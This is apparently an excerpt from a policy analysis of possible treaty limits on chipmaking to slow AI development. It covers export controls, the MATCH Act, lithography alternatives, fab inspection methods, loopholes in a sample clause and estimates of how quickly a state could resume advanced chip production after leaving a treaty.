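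CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) explains that the export controls block sales of the best immersion scanners to all of China, but block sales of lesser ones only to named companies. Most Chinese buyers could still get the lesser scanners, and the named companies could use machines they had bought earlier or obtained from others. SMIC and other Chinese firms bought $38 billion of equipment from the five largest allied toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. Senator Pete Ricketts, quoted in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, blames front companies.

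Small wording choices also mattered. A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that it covered machines that deposit cobalt by electroplating but not by electroless plating, which can do the same job. The Bureau of Industry and Security added electroless plating a year later. In December 2024 it also changed the definition of advanced DRAM (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). A treaty would need a way to make such corrections without a new round of ratification.

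Less is public about Japan. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands informally agreed in January 2023 to restrict lithography machines above certain performance thresholds, but did not publish the details, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Japan then extended its controls to a broader range of equipment related to immersion lithography. The Netherlands waited until September 2024 to add measurement and inspection machines and more immersion scanners to its controls, which gave Chinese buyers about two years to stockpile.

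### The MATCH Act

American legislators now want to drop performance thresholds for immersion scanners. As introduced in April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would deny China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba every immersion DUV scanner "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Officials would review the list of controlled equipment each year. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt, and the law would expire after five years.

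Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls, and American officials could extend the deadline once by up to 90 days. If an ally still refused, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's machines. The bill's basis for this is any American parts, software or technology in the machines. It also defines servicing broadly, to include remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice.

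Legislators have since softened the bill. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that an amendment dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching machines but kept all the restrictions on immersion scanners. Eastland reported in December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines. The original bill required officials to refuse it. By then congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation act. Congress had not yet passed that act, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

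The MATCH Act would close the overlay gap and much of the gap between named and unnamed companies, but it would do little about machines already in China. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese fabs own at least 340 DUV machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. Buyers could add to these before the allied deadline.

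ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the act would write into law a policy that each administration can now change at will. A treaty would have the same advantage over ordinary regulations, but it would be even harder to amend than a statute when a definition failed.

### Can a rule go by what a machine can do?

The American Enterprise Institute argues for a middle course in which officials would control scanners by their wavelength, aperture, overlay and use of immersion, all of which engineers can measure, and ignore what buyers say they will make. Officials would no longer have to judge each buyer's intentions or prove that an exporter knew about a misuse. The institute says the rule would still let some DUV and immersion machines through. It would later extend the controls to vital components, to stop buyers from importing a scanner in pieces.

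A capability rule is better than trusting declarations, but the four measures don't separate a 28 nm fab from a 7 nm one very well. Both can use the same immersion scanners, with the same wavelength and aperture. Only overlay is left to distinguish them, and a fab can improve its overlay with time. The rule would probably have to cover nearly all immersion scanners or else permit some that could make 7 nm chips.

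Graphien suggests that a rule on resolution should specify a maximum lens aperture. With a limit of 1.2 and the k1 of 0.27 that fabs achieve, a scanner could print lines at a pitch of 87 nm, fine enough for the 90 nm metal pitch of a 28 nm chip. Double patterning would reach about 43 nm, just short of the 40 nm that TSMC's first 7 nm process needs, but quadruple patterning could still reach 40 nm. ASML could set the limit in a scanner's software, so the treaty would also have to control who could unlock it.

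Export controls cannot block machines that China builds itself, but China could agree by treaty not to use them. For example, the institute says that SMIC has been testing an immersion scanner designed for 28 nm on 7 nm chips. The scanner appears to be the one by the Chinese start-up Yuliangsheng that CNAS also describes.

### Ways to print without EUV scanners

An EUV ban could push fabs towards other ways of printing fine patterns, such as nanoimprint. This method presses a patterned mould into a soft coating, so the wavelength of light doesn't limit the detail. Canon has sold a nanoimprint machine for chipmaking since 2023 and claims that it can print 14 nm lines. But the mould touches the wafer, which makes defects and alignment harder to control. Defects are less of a problem for memory chips than for processors.

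X-ray lithography uses much shorter wavelengths than EUV, often around 1 nm. The American start-up Substrate said in 2025 that it was developing a version powered by a particle accelerator. Other groups want to use accelerators to produce ordinary 13.5 nm EUV light, in place of the laser and tin droplets in ASML's scanners. Neither approach is used in commercial chip production.

A ban on "EUV scanners" would miss nanoimprint and might miss X-ray lithography. It would cover scanners that use EUV light from particle accelerators if the treaty defined them by wavelength, but perhaps not if it described ASML's light source. A ban on all lithography at wavelengths shorter than 193 nm would cover both X-rays and accelerator light. Adding a ban on advanced multipatterning would make nanoimprint more attractive, because a single impression can produce lines that would otherwise take several exposures.

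Export controls offer a model for covering the remaining methods. The control list reproduced in Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A ECCN categories* includes imprint machines that can make features of 45 nm or less, including those for hot embossing and micro-contact printing. It has a separate entry for machines that write patterns directly onto the wafer. Mask makers depend on similar electron-beam machines, so a treaty could not ban that technology altogether, but electron beams are far too slow for mass production.

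A 28 nm ceiling defined by pitch handles all these substitutes without naming any of them, since it applies to the finished chip.

A full ban on immersion DUV scanners would stop most normal 28 nm production but leave a determined state a possible route to 16 nm. Fabs would still have dry scanners, whose numerical aperture is about 0.93. These print a pitch of roughly 112 nm in a single exposure, which is too coarse for an ordinary 28 nm chip. With double patterning they could in principle reach 56 nm, finer than the 64 nm metal pitch of TSMC's 16 nm process, though poorer overlay would make this difficult. The ban would therefore need a pitch limit as well, and if that limit were reliable, the main reason to ban immersion scanners would be to lengthen breakout time.

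### A sample clause and its loopholes

A clause for a 28 nm ceiling might read:

> No Party shall make, or allow anyone on its territory to make, a logic circuit in which the centres of neighbouring features in the same layer are on average less than 76 nanometres apart, whatever method forms them. No Party shall possess equipment that prints circuit patterns with light of a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or imprint equipment that can form features of 45 nanometres or less.

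The words "on average" are there because lines on real wafers are never perfectly spaced. But a fab could exploit this wording by surrounding a small area of dense circuits with widely spaced ones, so the treaty would have to specify a small area over which inspectors take the average.

The phrase "in the same layer" also leaves a loophole. A fab could put odd-numbered lines at one height and even-numbered lines slightly above them, each set at a legal 80 nm pitch, and get wiring as dense as a 40 nm pitch. Inspectors could close this loophole by treating lines at nearly the same height as one layer.

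The clause would not restrict stacking. Bonding several legal dies together would not raise the computing power of each wafer, but building several levels of transistors on one wafer would. The clause would also allow narrower gates at the same spacing, which make transistors faster.

The most serious gap is that the clause covers only "logic" chips. Extending it to memory would outlaw most modern memory, since DRAM with an 18 nm half-pitch has lines 36 nm apart. But the exemption would let memory fabs keep their immersion scanners, multipatterning recipes and practised engineers, and a government that left the treaty could move those people and machines to logic. A member government might also try to hide processor circuits on chips that it declared as memory. The drafters could set a separate ceiling for DRAM, as the American rules do, but any ceiling high enough to allow the memory in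 ordinary computers would preserve much of this skill.

### What each line would cost civilians

Apple's phone processors give a rough idea of what consumers would lose. The dates below show when Apple used each generation of chips. New designs made on the same process would perform better than the originals, and the same is true of AI chips.

| Limit | Best ordinary process left | Comparable phone | Effect on memory |
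|---|---|---|---|
| EUV ban | 7 nm | 2018 (iPhone XS) | The newest DRAM returns to multipatterning; flash unaffected |
| EUV ban, no quadruple patterning | 7 nm with wider-spaced fins | Slightly behind 2018 | Also hits DRAM at about 18 nm and below |
| 28 nm ceiling | 28 nm | 2013 (iPhone 5s) | Severe, unless memory has its own limit |
| Full ban on immersion DUV and EUV | About 65 nm without multipatterning | 2009 (iPhone 3GS) | Severe for DRAM and flash |

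An EUV ban would affect servers less than phones. TSMC made AMD's 2019 server chips on its first 7 nm process, which did not use EUV, and data centres could buy more of these chips and pay for the extra electricity. Phones have small batteries and no room for more chips. A 28 nm ceiling would set servers back by more than a decade too.

Graphien wrote in 2023 that DRAM would not need EUV for several generations after 18 nm and that flash memory never would. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron nevertheless use EUV for some layers of their newest DRAM because it saves steps. Under an EUV ban, they could go back to immersion lithography at higher cost. China's CXMT has no EUV scanners, so it would not have to change anything.

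The same is true of logic chips. A worldwide EUV ban would cost Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands a great deal. TSMC earns more than half its wafer revenue at 5 nm and 3 nm, and ASML would lose its most valuable product. SMIC could continue as before. Under a 28 nm ceiling, SMIC would lose its 7 nm lines, perhaps 5 to 10 percent of its output, while TSMC would lose nearly everything that distinguishes it from other chipmakers. According to Hindustan Times, China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips. The ceiling would therefore make China the largest producer of the most advanced logic chips allowed.

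A ban on immersion DUV would extend the harm to cars and household electronics, which depend on 28 nm chips. Hindustan Times expects even the MATCH Act, which would stop China from buying new machines, to tighten the supply of these chips and of older memory when memory prices are already rising sharply. The act would also hurt toolmakers. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. China accounted for 19 percent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and for a larger share at Applied Materials in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. These sales help pay for the research that keeps the companies ahead of their Chinese rivals.

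### One ceiling for everyone, or only for some?

There is a precedent for selective limits on working fabs. In February 2023 Alan Estevez, then the American official in charge of export controls, said that Taiwanese and South Korean plants in China would probably face a cap on how advanced their chips could be, such as a maximum number of layers for flash memory, according to CSIS. Such a cap would closely resemble a node ceiling, though it would depend on American licences and the companies' need for American machines.

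CNAS argues for limits on China alone. It reasons that China can make up for weaker chips by producing more of them, so its access to older scanners matters, and that keeping the American lead in AI is worth the cost to allied companies. CNAS concedes that ASML, Tokyo Electron and Nikon would bear commercial losses while American chipmakers and AI companies gained from weaker Chinese competition. This option burdens civilians outside China the least, and exporters can start without China's consent.

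The Dutch government objects to how the United States would enforce such limits. Its foreign ministry wants each country to set its own export rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that lost sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. By one estimate in Hindustan Times, local suppliers' share of China's equipment market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. That rise is consistent with Dassen's argument, but also with CNAS's reply that Beijing had been pursuing independence for years and would have continued regardless.

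China would have little reason to sign a treaty that held only China to 28 nm. It could object that it would be giving up its 7 nm lines and its chance to catch up while the other side kept improving its chips. A universal ceiling would remove this objection. It would also cover Chinese-made scanners, which export controls cannot restrict.

Washington would just as predictably object to a universal EUV ban. By the earlier estimates, a TSMC 5 nm wafer provides three to six times as much computing power as a SMIC wafer. If TSMC had to go back to 7 nm and kept good yields, that advantage would shrink to about 1.7 to 3.3 times, while China would give up only scanners it does not yet have. The bargain would look fairer as China came closer to having its own EUV scanners. CNAS cites December 2025 reports of a Chinese prototype that would not be commercially viable until 2030 at the earliest.

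Much of this disagreement is about the treaty's purpose. A selective ceiling could preserve one side's lead, but it would not slow AI worldwide, because developers elsewhere could keep buying 3 nm chips. A universal ceiling could slow everyone, but it would also block production of the advanced chips used in phones and servers that people already rely on. A compromise might permit a few jointly supervised fabs to make civilian processors more advanced than the ceiling allows, for all members. Those fabs would also be the quickest place to restart production of modern AI chips, so the choice of host country could be as contentious as the ceiling.

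## How could inspectors tell that a fab was keeping to its limit?

Inspectors could check an EUV ban mostly by counting machines. A 28 nm ceiling is harder, because a fab can break it with immersion scanners it is allowed to own, so inspectors would have to check how the fab uses them. The best single test would be to take wafers at random from the production line and measure their pitch, which requires access to every wafer in the building. When SMIC began making 7 nm chips, outsiders without such access took about a year to find out.

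### Counting EUV scanners

An EUV scanner is about the size of a bus and draws roughly a megawatt of electricity. ASML, the only company that sells them, knows where it delivered each one and which ones its engineers still service. Inspectors could compare ASML's deliveries with the state's declaration and with the machines they find in its fabs.

Inspectors would have to go inside. A satellite cannot see into a fab, and a large fab can draw a hundred megawatts or more, so one extra scanner would barely show on the electricity meter. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, argue that inspectors who found EUV scanners at a site could tell fairly easily what kinds of chip it can make. The number of lithography machines, or even the floor area, would give an upper limit on its output. Inspectors would learn less from finding no EUV scanners,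 since SMIC makes 7 nm chips without any.

Fabs that already own EUV scanners would have to remove them or leave them idle under seal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA keeps stored nuclear material in tamper-indicating containers or under its own cameras, so that inspectors don't have to recount it as often. The same methods would suit idle scanners and would expose few trade secrets beyond how many machines each company has and where.

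ASML's records would not cover a scanner that ASML did not build, such as a production version of the reported Chinese prototype. Inspectors would have to track its parts instead. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, count fewer than 100 critical components of chipmaking machines that governments should restrict. They complain that American rules kept EUV scanners out of China but not the scanners' most critical part, the EUV optics made by the German company Zeiss. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate tracking materials, components and EUV machines as moderately feasible, with one to three years of preparation.

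### Signs of multipatterning

A fab that uses multipatterning sends each wafer through its scanners more times. By the mask counts given earlier, a 28 nm wafer takes 30 to 40 exposures and a 7 nm wafer made without EUV takes about 87. Inspectors could divide a fab's total exposures by its number of finished wafers. They would easily spot a fab that made only 7 nm chips, but they could miss a small illegal line inside a large legal fab.

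Suppose a fab finishes 50,000 wafers a month and makes 5 percent of them at 7 nm. If its 28 nm wafers take 35 exposures each, the average is:

0.95 × 35 + 0.05 × 87 = 37.6

A fab making 2,500 illegal wafers a month could still average a number of exposures per wafer that is normal for 28 nm. Those wafers could supply 100,000 H100-equivalents in two to seven months, depending on whether the fab's yields were closer to TSMC's or SMIC's. The fab could divert nearly 10 percent of its wafers before the average passed 40 exposures. Counting only immersion exposures would make the illegal wafers stand out more, since a 28 nm fab prints its coarser layers on older scanners, but the legal wafers would still pull the average down. Competitors could also use the figures to learn how busy the fab is and roughly how complex its process is.

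Mask sets give more specific evidence, because an engineer who saw a whole set could tell from the split layers and the cut masks where the fab meant to use multipatterning. One mask alone might not show this, because the first mask in quadruple patterning can carry plain lines at a legal pitch of 80 or 90 nm. A fab could also keep its illegal masks in another building until the inspectors left. A full mask set contains the layout of a customer's chip, which makes it the most sensitive item on this list. Inspectors could limit how much of the layout they see by counting the masks for each layer and examining only a few spots under a microscope.

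The ratio of etching and deposition tools to scanners is less sensitive but also less informative. A layer printed in one exposure needs one main etch. A quadruple-patterned layer with two cut masks needs three exposures and about seven etching or removal steps: two for the spacers, two to remove the mandrels, one to transfer the lines and two for the cuts. That raises etches per exposure from 1 to about 2.3, but only on that layer. TSMC's first 7 nm process used quadruple patterning only for the fins, so the ratio for the whole fab would change much less. A fab might also own spare etching machines for ordinary reasons.

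American regulators have faced the same ambiguity. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security moved seven kinds of equipment to a less restrictive list in December 2024 because fabs commonly use them for older chips. Another new list covers tools, including optical measuring equipment, that can support advanced production but also have legitimate uses elsewhere. An inspector who found such a tool would know that the fab could use it for advanced production, but would not have evidence that it had.

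Overlay measurements would also be inconclusive. A fab that lines up several exposures in one layer has to measure their alignment more often and more accurately. An error of 2.5 nm at a 40 nm pitch narrows the gaps between lines by about the same proportion as an error of 5.6 nm at the 90 nm pitch of a 28 nm chip. If a fab declared 28 nm production but regularly reprinted layers that were 3 nm out of line, inspectors could reasonably ask why. But the fab might just be careful, and a fab that was breaking its limit could use self-aligned methods, which don't require such precise alignment. Overlay records would also show rivals how well the fab controls its process.

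Inspectors could settle many of these doubts with scanner logs if they could trust them. A scanner records which wafer it exposed, when and with which mask, so its log would show if a wafer came back for a second exposure of the same layer. Patel and colleagues say that all advanced chipmaking machines already send some detailed data to their manufacturers' support staff. Inspectors could compare that data with the fab's own copy. But China's national security laws forbid American companies to share this data with foreign parties, so a treaty would need an exception.

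Complete logs would also contain the doses and settings that make up much of a fab's recipe. Inspectors could ask to see only which wafer and mask each exposure used and when it happened, or install their own counter where wafers enter the scanner. Baker reports that the IAEA uses unattended counters at some nuclear sites and protects such equipment with seals and authenticated data. Even an accurate scanner log would leave out the spacer steps, which happen in other machines.

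### Measuring the chips

A laboratory can cut through a chip and measure its pitch under an electron microscope. This measurement is strong evidence of whether a fab kept to a ceiling defined by pitch, because pitch is what the treaty limits. It is much weaker evidence of whether the fab kept to an EUV ban, because a fab can reach the same pitch with or without EUV. TSMC's original 7 nm process, which uses no EUV, and its 6 nm process, which uses some, both have a tightest metal pitch of 40 nm.

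Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could sample chips partway through production, in their case to check for required security features. Random sampling would also catch the small illegal line that an average of exposures would miss. If a share f of the wafers is illegal, the chance of finding at least one among n random samples is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of the wafers were illegal, inspectors who tested 59 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The fab would have to let them choose from every wafer in the building, including those in storage. Inspectors would also need to visit often enough that an illegal batch couldn't start and finish between visits. At 7 nm, a batch takes roughly three months to pass through the fab. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits and random selection for the same reasons.

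Both sides would also have to agree in advance on how to measure a chip's features. Patel and colleagues report that the American limit of 2022 covered CXMT's memory until 2023, when officials changed the formula for half-pitch. The memory was then exempt, even though CXMT had not changed its process.

Testing chips already on sale exposes little that competitors could not learn by buying the chips and cutting them open, but unfinished wafers can reveal designs and processes that a company has not yet launched. Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech* notes that TSMC has sued SMIC twice for copying its technology, so TSMC would presumably object to inspectors with ties to a Chinese rival. The START I treaty on nuclear missiles offers a partial answer. Host countries escorted inspectors, controlled their travel and supplied some of their equipment,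 and inspectors could test that equipment for sabotage. A fab could likewise measure wafers on its own microscope, and inspectors could check the microscope with a sample of known pitch.

### The year before anyone identified SMIC's 7 nm chip

Outsiders who cannot enter a fab have to wait for its chips to reach the market to examine them. SMIC had been making a 7 nm chip for bitcoin-mining machines since at least July 2021. Stratfor's *China* (2022) dates Bloomberg's report of TechInsights' discovery of the chip to 21 July 2022. The delay was about a year or more.

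TechInsights was cautious at first, writing in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* that SMIC "appears to have used" 7 nm technology and that the chip might lead to a true 7 nm process with compact memory cells as well as logic. Mining chips are unusually simple, so this one could not show whether SMIC could make a full processor. After a closer comparison with TSMC's process, TechInsights published *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*. Under a treaty, an accused government could have used the time between the two findings to dispute the first.

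At SMIC's estimated yields, a secret line would have needed only about 640 to 1,400 wafers a month to make 100,000 H100-equivalents in that year. The mining chip was also on sale, whereas a government might keep secretly made AI chips in its own data centres, where no outside laboratory could get one. But SMIC had no duty to hand over samples, and treaty inspectors inside the fab could have measured the wafers before SMIC finished them.

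### Two fabs joined by a bridge

Inspectors also have to decide where a fab ends. Patel and colleagues reported in October 2024 that a wafer bridge joins two SMIC fabs, with an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One fab made advanced logic for AI chips and was on the Entity List, the American list of restricted buyers. The other ran only older processes, according to its declarations, and could import most of the tools that the first could not. Patel and colleagues regard the two as effectively one fab. They give no direct evidence that restricted wafers crossed the bridge, but find it hard to believe that none did.

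The opportunity alone is a problem for an inspector. SMIC could do some of the extra etching next door and bring the wafers back, and neither building's tools would look out of proportion. A fab could also do this without a bridge between the buildings. Patel and colleagues used satellite photographs to identify Pengjin, an unlisted company that was building across the street from PXW, a restricted maker of advanced logic. They found another unlisted fab, belonging to Pensun, beside SMIC. CSIS later reported that SMIC had bought machines from Pensun, which supports the suspicion in that case. Patel and colleagues also note that a buyer can have machines delivered to a warehouse and move them later.

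The United States changed its rules within weeks. A building physically connected to an advanced fab now counts as part of the same facility unless officials clear it in an advisory opinion, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) adds that the new measures also name PXW and certain SMIC affiliates. The rule on connected buildings would not cover a separate building across the street. A treaty could instead treat everything inside a monitored perimeter as one site, and require inspectors to check the wafers that enter and leave it.

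This also has a nuclear precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union, Baker writes, each posted 30 monitors beside missile assembly plants in the other's territory to check every departing object large enough to hold a banned missile, without entering the plant. Wafers are much easier to smuggle than missiles. A standard carrier box holds 25, so the 5,200 wafers needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents at 7 nm would fit in 208 boxes. Wafers also leave no trace in the fab comparable to the uranium particles that inspectors can find by wiping a surface at a suspected nuclear site. Inspectors would probably do better to copy the IAEA's practice of checking a building against its plans during and after construction, which could reveal a bridge or a hidden room.

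### How feasible is fab inspection?

Scher and Thiergart rate physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation. Inspectors would use cameras, stock audits and interviews with employees to check that a fab had the capacity it claimed, built any required security features into its chips, and made or shipped nothing without authorisation. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading these checks, but they think whistleblowers may be enough to expose a secret chip supply chain.

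Scher also co-wrote the paper by Barnett and colleagues, which gives the same task a medium rating, meaning it still needs significant effort before real use. The two papers use different scales, so their ratings do not strictly contradict each other, but both are estimates rather than the results of trial inspections.

Neither rating is specifically for a node ceiling, and such a ceiling would give inspectors more sites to cover. Scher and Thiergart say that fewer than 20 plants make the newest AI chips. A ceiling at 28 nm would require inspectors to watch every fab with immersion scanners, and Chinese fabs alone own at least 340 DUV machines.

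Koopmanschap and Barten argue that controls on fabs will weaken as violations require less compute. They think nobody could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. If better algorithms let a developer do something dangerous with far less compute, a smaller and simpler secret fab would be enough. They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first, since the fabs would still be larger and easier to find. They suggest that tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips would make the controls on fabs last longer.

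That argument concerns secret fabs, but a similar problem arises in declared ones. Making 100,000 H100-equivalents takes about 5,200 wafers, which is 0.9 percent of the output of a fab that finishes 600,000 wafers a year. Inspectors would need to sample about 340 wafers at random over the year to have a 95 percent chance of finding one of the 5,200. If 10,000 H100-equivalents were enough to matter, the fab would need to divert only 520 wafers, and inspectors would have to sample about 3,500 for the same chance.

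### Confidence under each limit

The ratings below are rough judgements for a declared fab that gives inspectors continuous access. Under all three limits, confidence that a state has no undeclared fab would depend on intelligence and whistleblowers.

| Limit | Best evidence | Confidence | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV ban | Scanner counts and ASML's records | High | A scanner from another maker, hidden elsewhere |
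| EUV ban plus a ban on quadruple patterning | Pitch of sampled wafers, scanner logs | Medium, or low if the clause sets no pitch | Short runs of illegal wafers |
| 28 nm ceiling | Pitch of sampled wafers | Medium to high | Short runs, and logic made in memory fabs |

The EUV ban is the easiest of the three to check, but even if a state were nearly certain that its rival was complying, the rival could still be making 7 nm AI chips in bulk without EUV.

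A ban on quadruple patterning would be easier to verify if it set a minimum pitch than if it only named forbidden methods. Inspectors could measure the pitch on a sampled wafer, and a pitch clearly below 38 nm would show that the fab had gone beyond double patterning. If the ban only named methods, inspectors would have to infer the method from the finished pattern and the logs, and the fab could dispute their reading. Either way, they would get little warning of a breach, because a fab that lawfully prints lines at a 40 nm pitch already has most of the tools it needs to go further.

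A 28 nm ceiling leaves a wider margin, since a fab has to shrink its metal pitch from 90 to 64 nm to reach even the next node. But if the ceiling exempted memory chips, a DRAM fab could lawfully use multipatterning routinely, and its tools, exposure counts and logs would look much like those of an illegal logic fab. Inspectors would also have to sample its wafers and look for processor circuits among the regular grids of memory cells.

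## How long would a limited state need to make advanced chips after leaving the treaty?

The time depends mostly on what scanners and experience the state still has. A state that kept its immersion scanners and had made 7 nm chips before could probably finish 100,000 H100-equivalents 10 to 19 months after leaving a 28 nm ceiling. A state with the same scanners but no experience below 28 nm would need about four and a half to seven years. A state that had to build its own immersion scanners might need three to twelve years, even if it started from China's position in 2026, and EUV scanners would take longer. These figures come from adding up the times for separate steps, and some of those times are guesses.

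### The steps and how long each takes

A state that lacks the right machines has to get them first. Entegris' *End to End Manufacturing Excellence* cites Stephen Rothrock of ATREG, a firm that brokers fab sales, who says that owners in Asia can reserve scarce tools 18 to 24 months ahead. Such reservations require willing sellers, and foreign toolmakers would presumably refuse to supply a state that had left the treaty. It would then have to rely on domestic, second-hand or smuggled machines.

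The state might also need a new fab building. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey 2021) found that about 635 new fabs took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to the start of production. In China the average for the 2010s was 675 days, or 22 months. A state that already ran 28 nm fabs could convert one of them and skip this step.

Hamling's *Tooling up the CHIPS Act* reports that installing an ordinary fab tool takes a specialist team from its manufacturer several weeks. A fab needs hundreds of tools, but several teams can work at once. EUV scanners take longer. Rapidus, a state-backed Japanese company that plans to make 2 nm chips, received its first one in December 2024 and exposed a wafer with it on 1 April 2025. Rapidus's chief executive claimed that nobody had ever done this within three months of delivery, according to TrendForce. Production comes much later than the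 first exposed wafer. Intel finished its acceptance tests on a newer type of EUV scanner in December 2025 and was aiming for trial production with it in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. For a whole fab, Supplyics' *2026 Semiconductor Fab Construction Timeline and Global Capacity Utilization Analysis*, a weaker source, allows 12 to 15 months to install and qualify the tools and another 6 to 12 months to raise yields.

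The time for chip design and mask making is harder to estimate. Rapidus had planned to give customers its design kits, the files that describe what the fab can make, in the year to March 2027. It planned to start production between October 2027 and March 2028. That schedule would leave between half a year and two years to design a chip, make the masks and run the first wafers. Designers can do much of their work while engineers are still developing the process, but they can't finish until the process has settled. Rapidus has now postponed its AI chips to the year ending March 2029 or later because the more complex design kit isn't ready, according to a Nikkei report cited in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026).

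A 7 nm wafer then takes about three months to pass through the fab, at roughly one mask a day. Epoch AI estimates that the finished chips ship about 16 weeks after that. For a given wafer, neither of these last two steps can overlap with any other step.

| Step | Time | What can run alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining tools | None if kept; 18–24 months for scarce tools from willing sellers | Building, chip design |
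| New building, if needed | About 22 months in China | Ordering tools, chip design |
| Installing and qualifying tools | Weeks for one tool, 3 months or more for an EUV scanner, 12–15 months for a fab | Chip design, early process work |
| Restoring or developing the process | Months to restore, years to develop | Later tool deliveries, most chip design |
| Chip design and masks | None if kept; otherwise 6–24 months, including first wafers | Process work |
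| One pass through the fab | About 3 months | Nothing |
| Packaging and shipping | About 4 months | Production of later wafers |
| Raising yield | 6–12 months, sometimes years | Production |

A state can start making AI chips before it has finished raising yields. SMIC, for example, has sold 7 nm chips for years with yields that would be a serious problem for a commercial rival.

### A state that has made 7 nm chips before

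Suppose a state obeys a 28 nm ceiling for a few years but keeps its immersion scanners, its 7 nm recipe, most of the engineers who used that recipe, and the design of an earlier AI chip. When it leaves the treaty, it may have to move some etching and inspection machines from other fabs, which could take up to three months. It then has to get the 7 nm process working again.

The time needed to restore the process is an assumption. Engineers test changes by running wafers, and a full pass takes three months. If they need one to three passes, restoring the process takes three to nine months. Mask makers can work during the same period, so masks add no time. Production wafers then take three months, and packaging and shipping take four, for a total of 10 to 16 months.

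The number of chips hardly affects how long the state would need. At SMIC's estimated yields, 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 7,700 to 17,000 wafers. By the earlier estimates, a fab with 21 immersion scanners could print 20,000 wafers a month even under cautious assumptions, so it could start them all within a month. Ten times as many chips would take four to eight months of output.

The ceiling accounts for only part of the delay, because even a fab already making 7 nm phone processors would need about seven months to produce and ship a batch of AI chips. The ceiling adds the 3 to 12 months that the state would spend moving tools and restoring its process. A government could shorten this added time by ordering masks or rehearsing difficult steps on memory chips before it announced its withdrawal. Other states would then have less warning than the full breakout time, because some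 of that time would pass before they noticed.

An EUV ban would add no delay for 7 nm chips, because the state could legally make them while in the treaty. To delay the state much longer under either limit, a treaty would have to change what the state has when it leaves, for example by removing tools, controlling spare parts or limiting stocks of chips.

### A state that has the scanners but not the experience

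Now suppose the state has the same immersion scanners but has never made anything finer than 28 nm. TSMC, the best chipmaker in the industry, took about six and a half years to go from 28 nm chips in 2011 to 7 nm chips in 2018, with three other generations (20, 16 and 10 nm) in between.

SMIC caught up faster, going from 28 nm to 7 nm in less than four years. Its most advanced process in production was still 28 nm in 2017, when Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, became its co-chief executive. By July 2021 it was making 7 nm chips, but these were simple ones for mining bitcoin, and a SMIC-made 7 nm processor didn't appear in a phone until two years later. AI Futures Project credits Liang and the engineers he brought with him for making SMIC a global player.

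The state would therefore probably need four to six and a half years to develop the process. It could obtain missing tools and design its chip during that time. The final seven months bring the total to about four and a half to seven years. AI chips could take longer because their dies are large.

The state would have some advantages over SMIC in 2017. Laboratories have cut up and measured 7 nm chips made without EUV, so the state would know that such chips are possible and which pitches work. But a state that had just broken a treaty probably couldn't buy most of its machines from American, Dutch and Japanese companies, as SMIC could while it was learning.

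### Forecasting how long it takes to build a scanner

A state without usable scanners faces a much harder problem. In June 2026 AI Futures Project and the newsletter The Substrate published a joint forecast of when China will have its own scanners in large-scale commercial use. The forecast covers two milestones, immersion DUV scanners that can make 7 nm chips and EUV scanners that can make 5 nm chips. It starts from the history of ASML and uses two methods.

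The industry-level method measures how long the world's chip industry took to develop the technology and adds that period to the year China began. The product-level method starts from the ASML machine most similar to China's best machine today and counts how long ASML and its customers took to develop the technology from there.

| Milestone | Method | China's starting point | Years added | Result |
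|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with immersion DUV | Industry | 2002, founding of the scanner maker SMEE | 30 (first DUV research tool in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm in 2018) | 2032 |
| | Industry | 2011, SMEE's first DUV scanner | 27 (ASML's first DUV scanner in 1991 to 2018) | 2038 |
| | Product | 2025 prototype, similar to ASML's 2007 machines | 8 (to ASML's 1980Di in 2015) | 2033 |
| | Product | Same | 11 (to TSMC's 7 nm in 2018) | 2036 |
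| 5 nm with EUV | Industry | 2015, "Made in China 2025" industrial plan | 23 (an EUV consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm in 2020) | 2038 |
| | Industry | 2021, start of serious commercial efforts | 23 | 2044 |
| | Product | 2025 prototype, similar to a 2008 ASML demonstration tool | 12 (to 2020) | 2037 |
| | Product | 2025 prototype, similar to a 2006 tool | 14 (to 2020) | 2039 |

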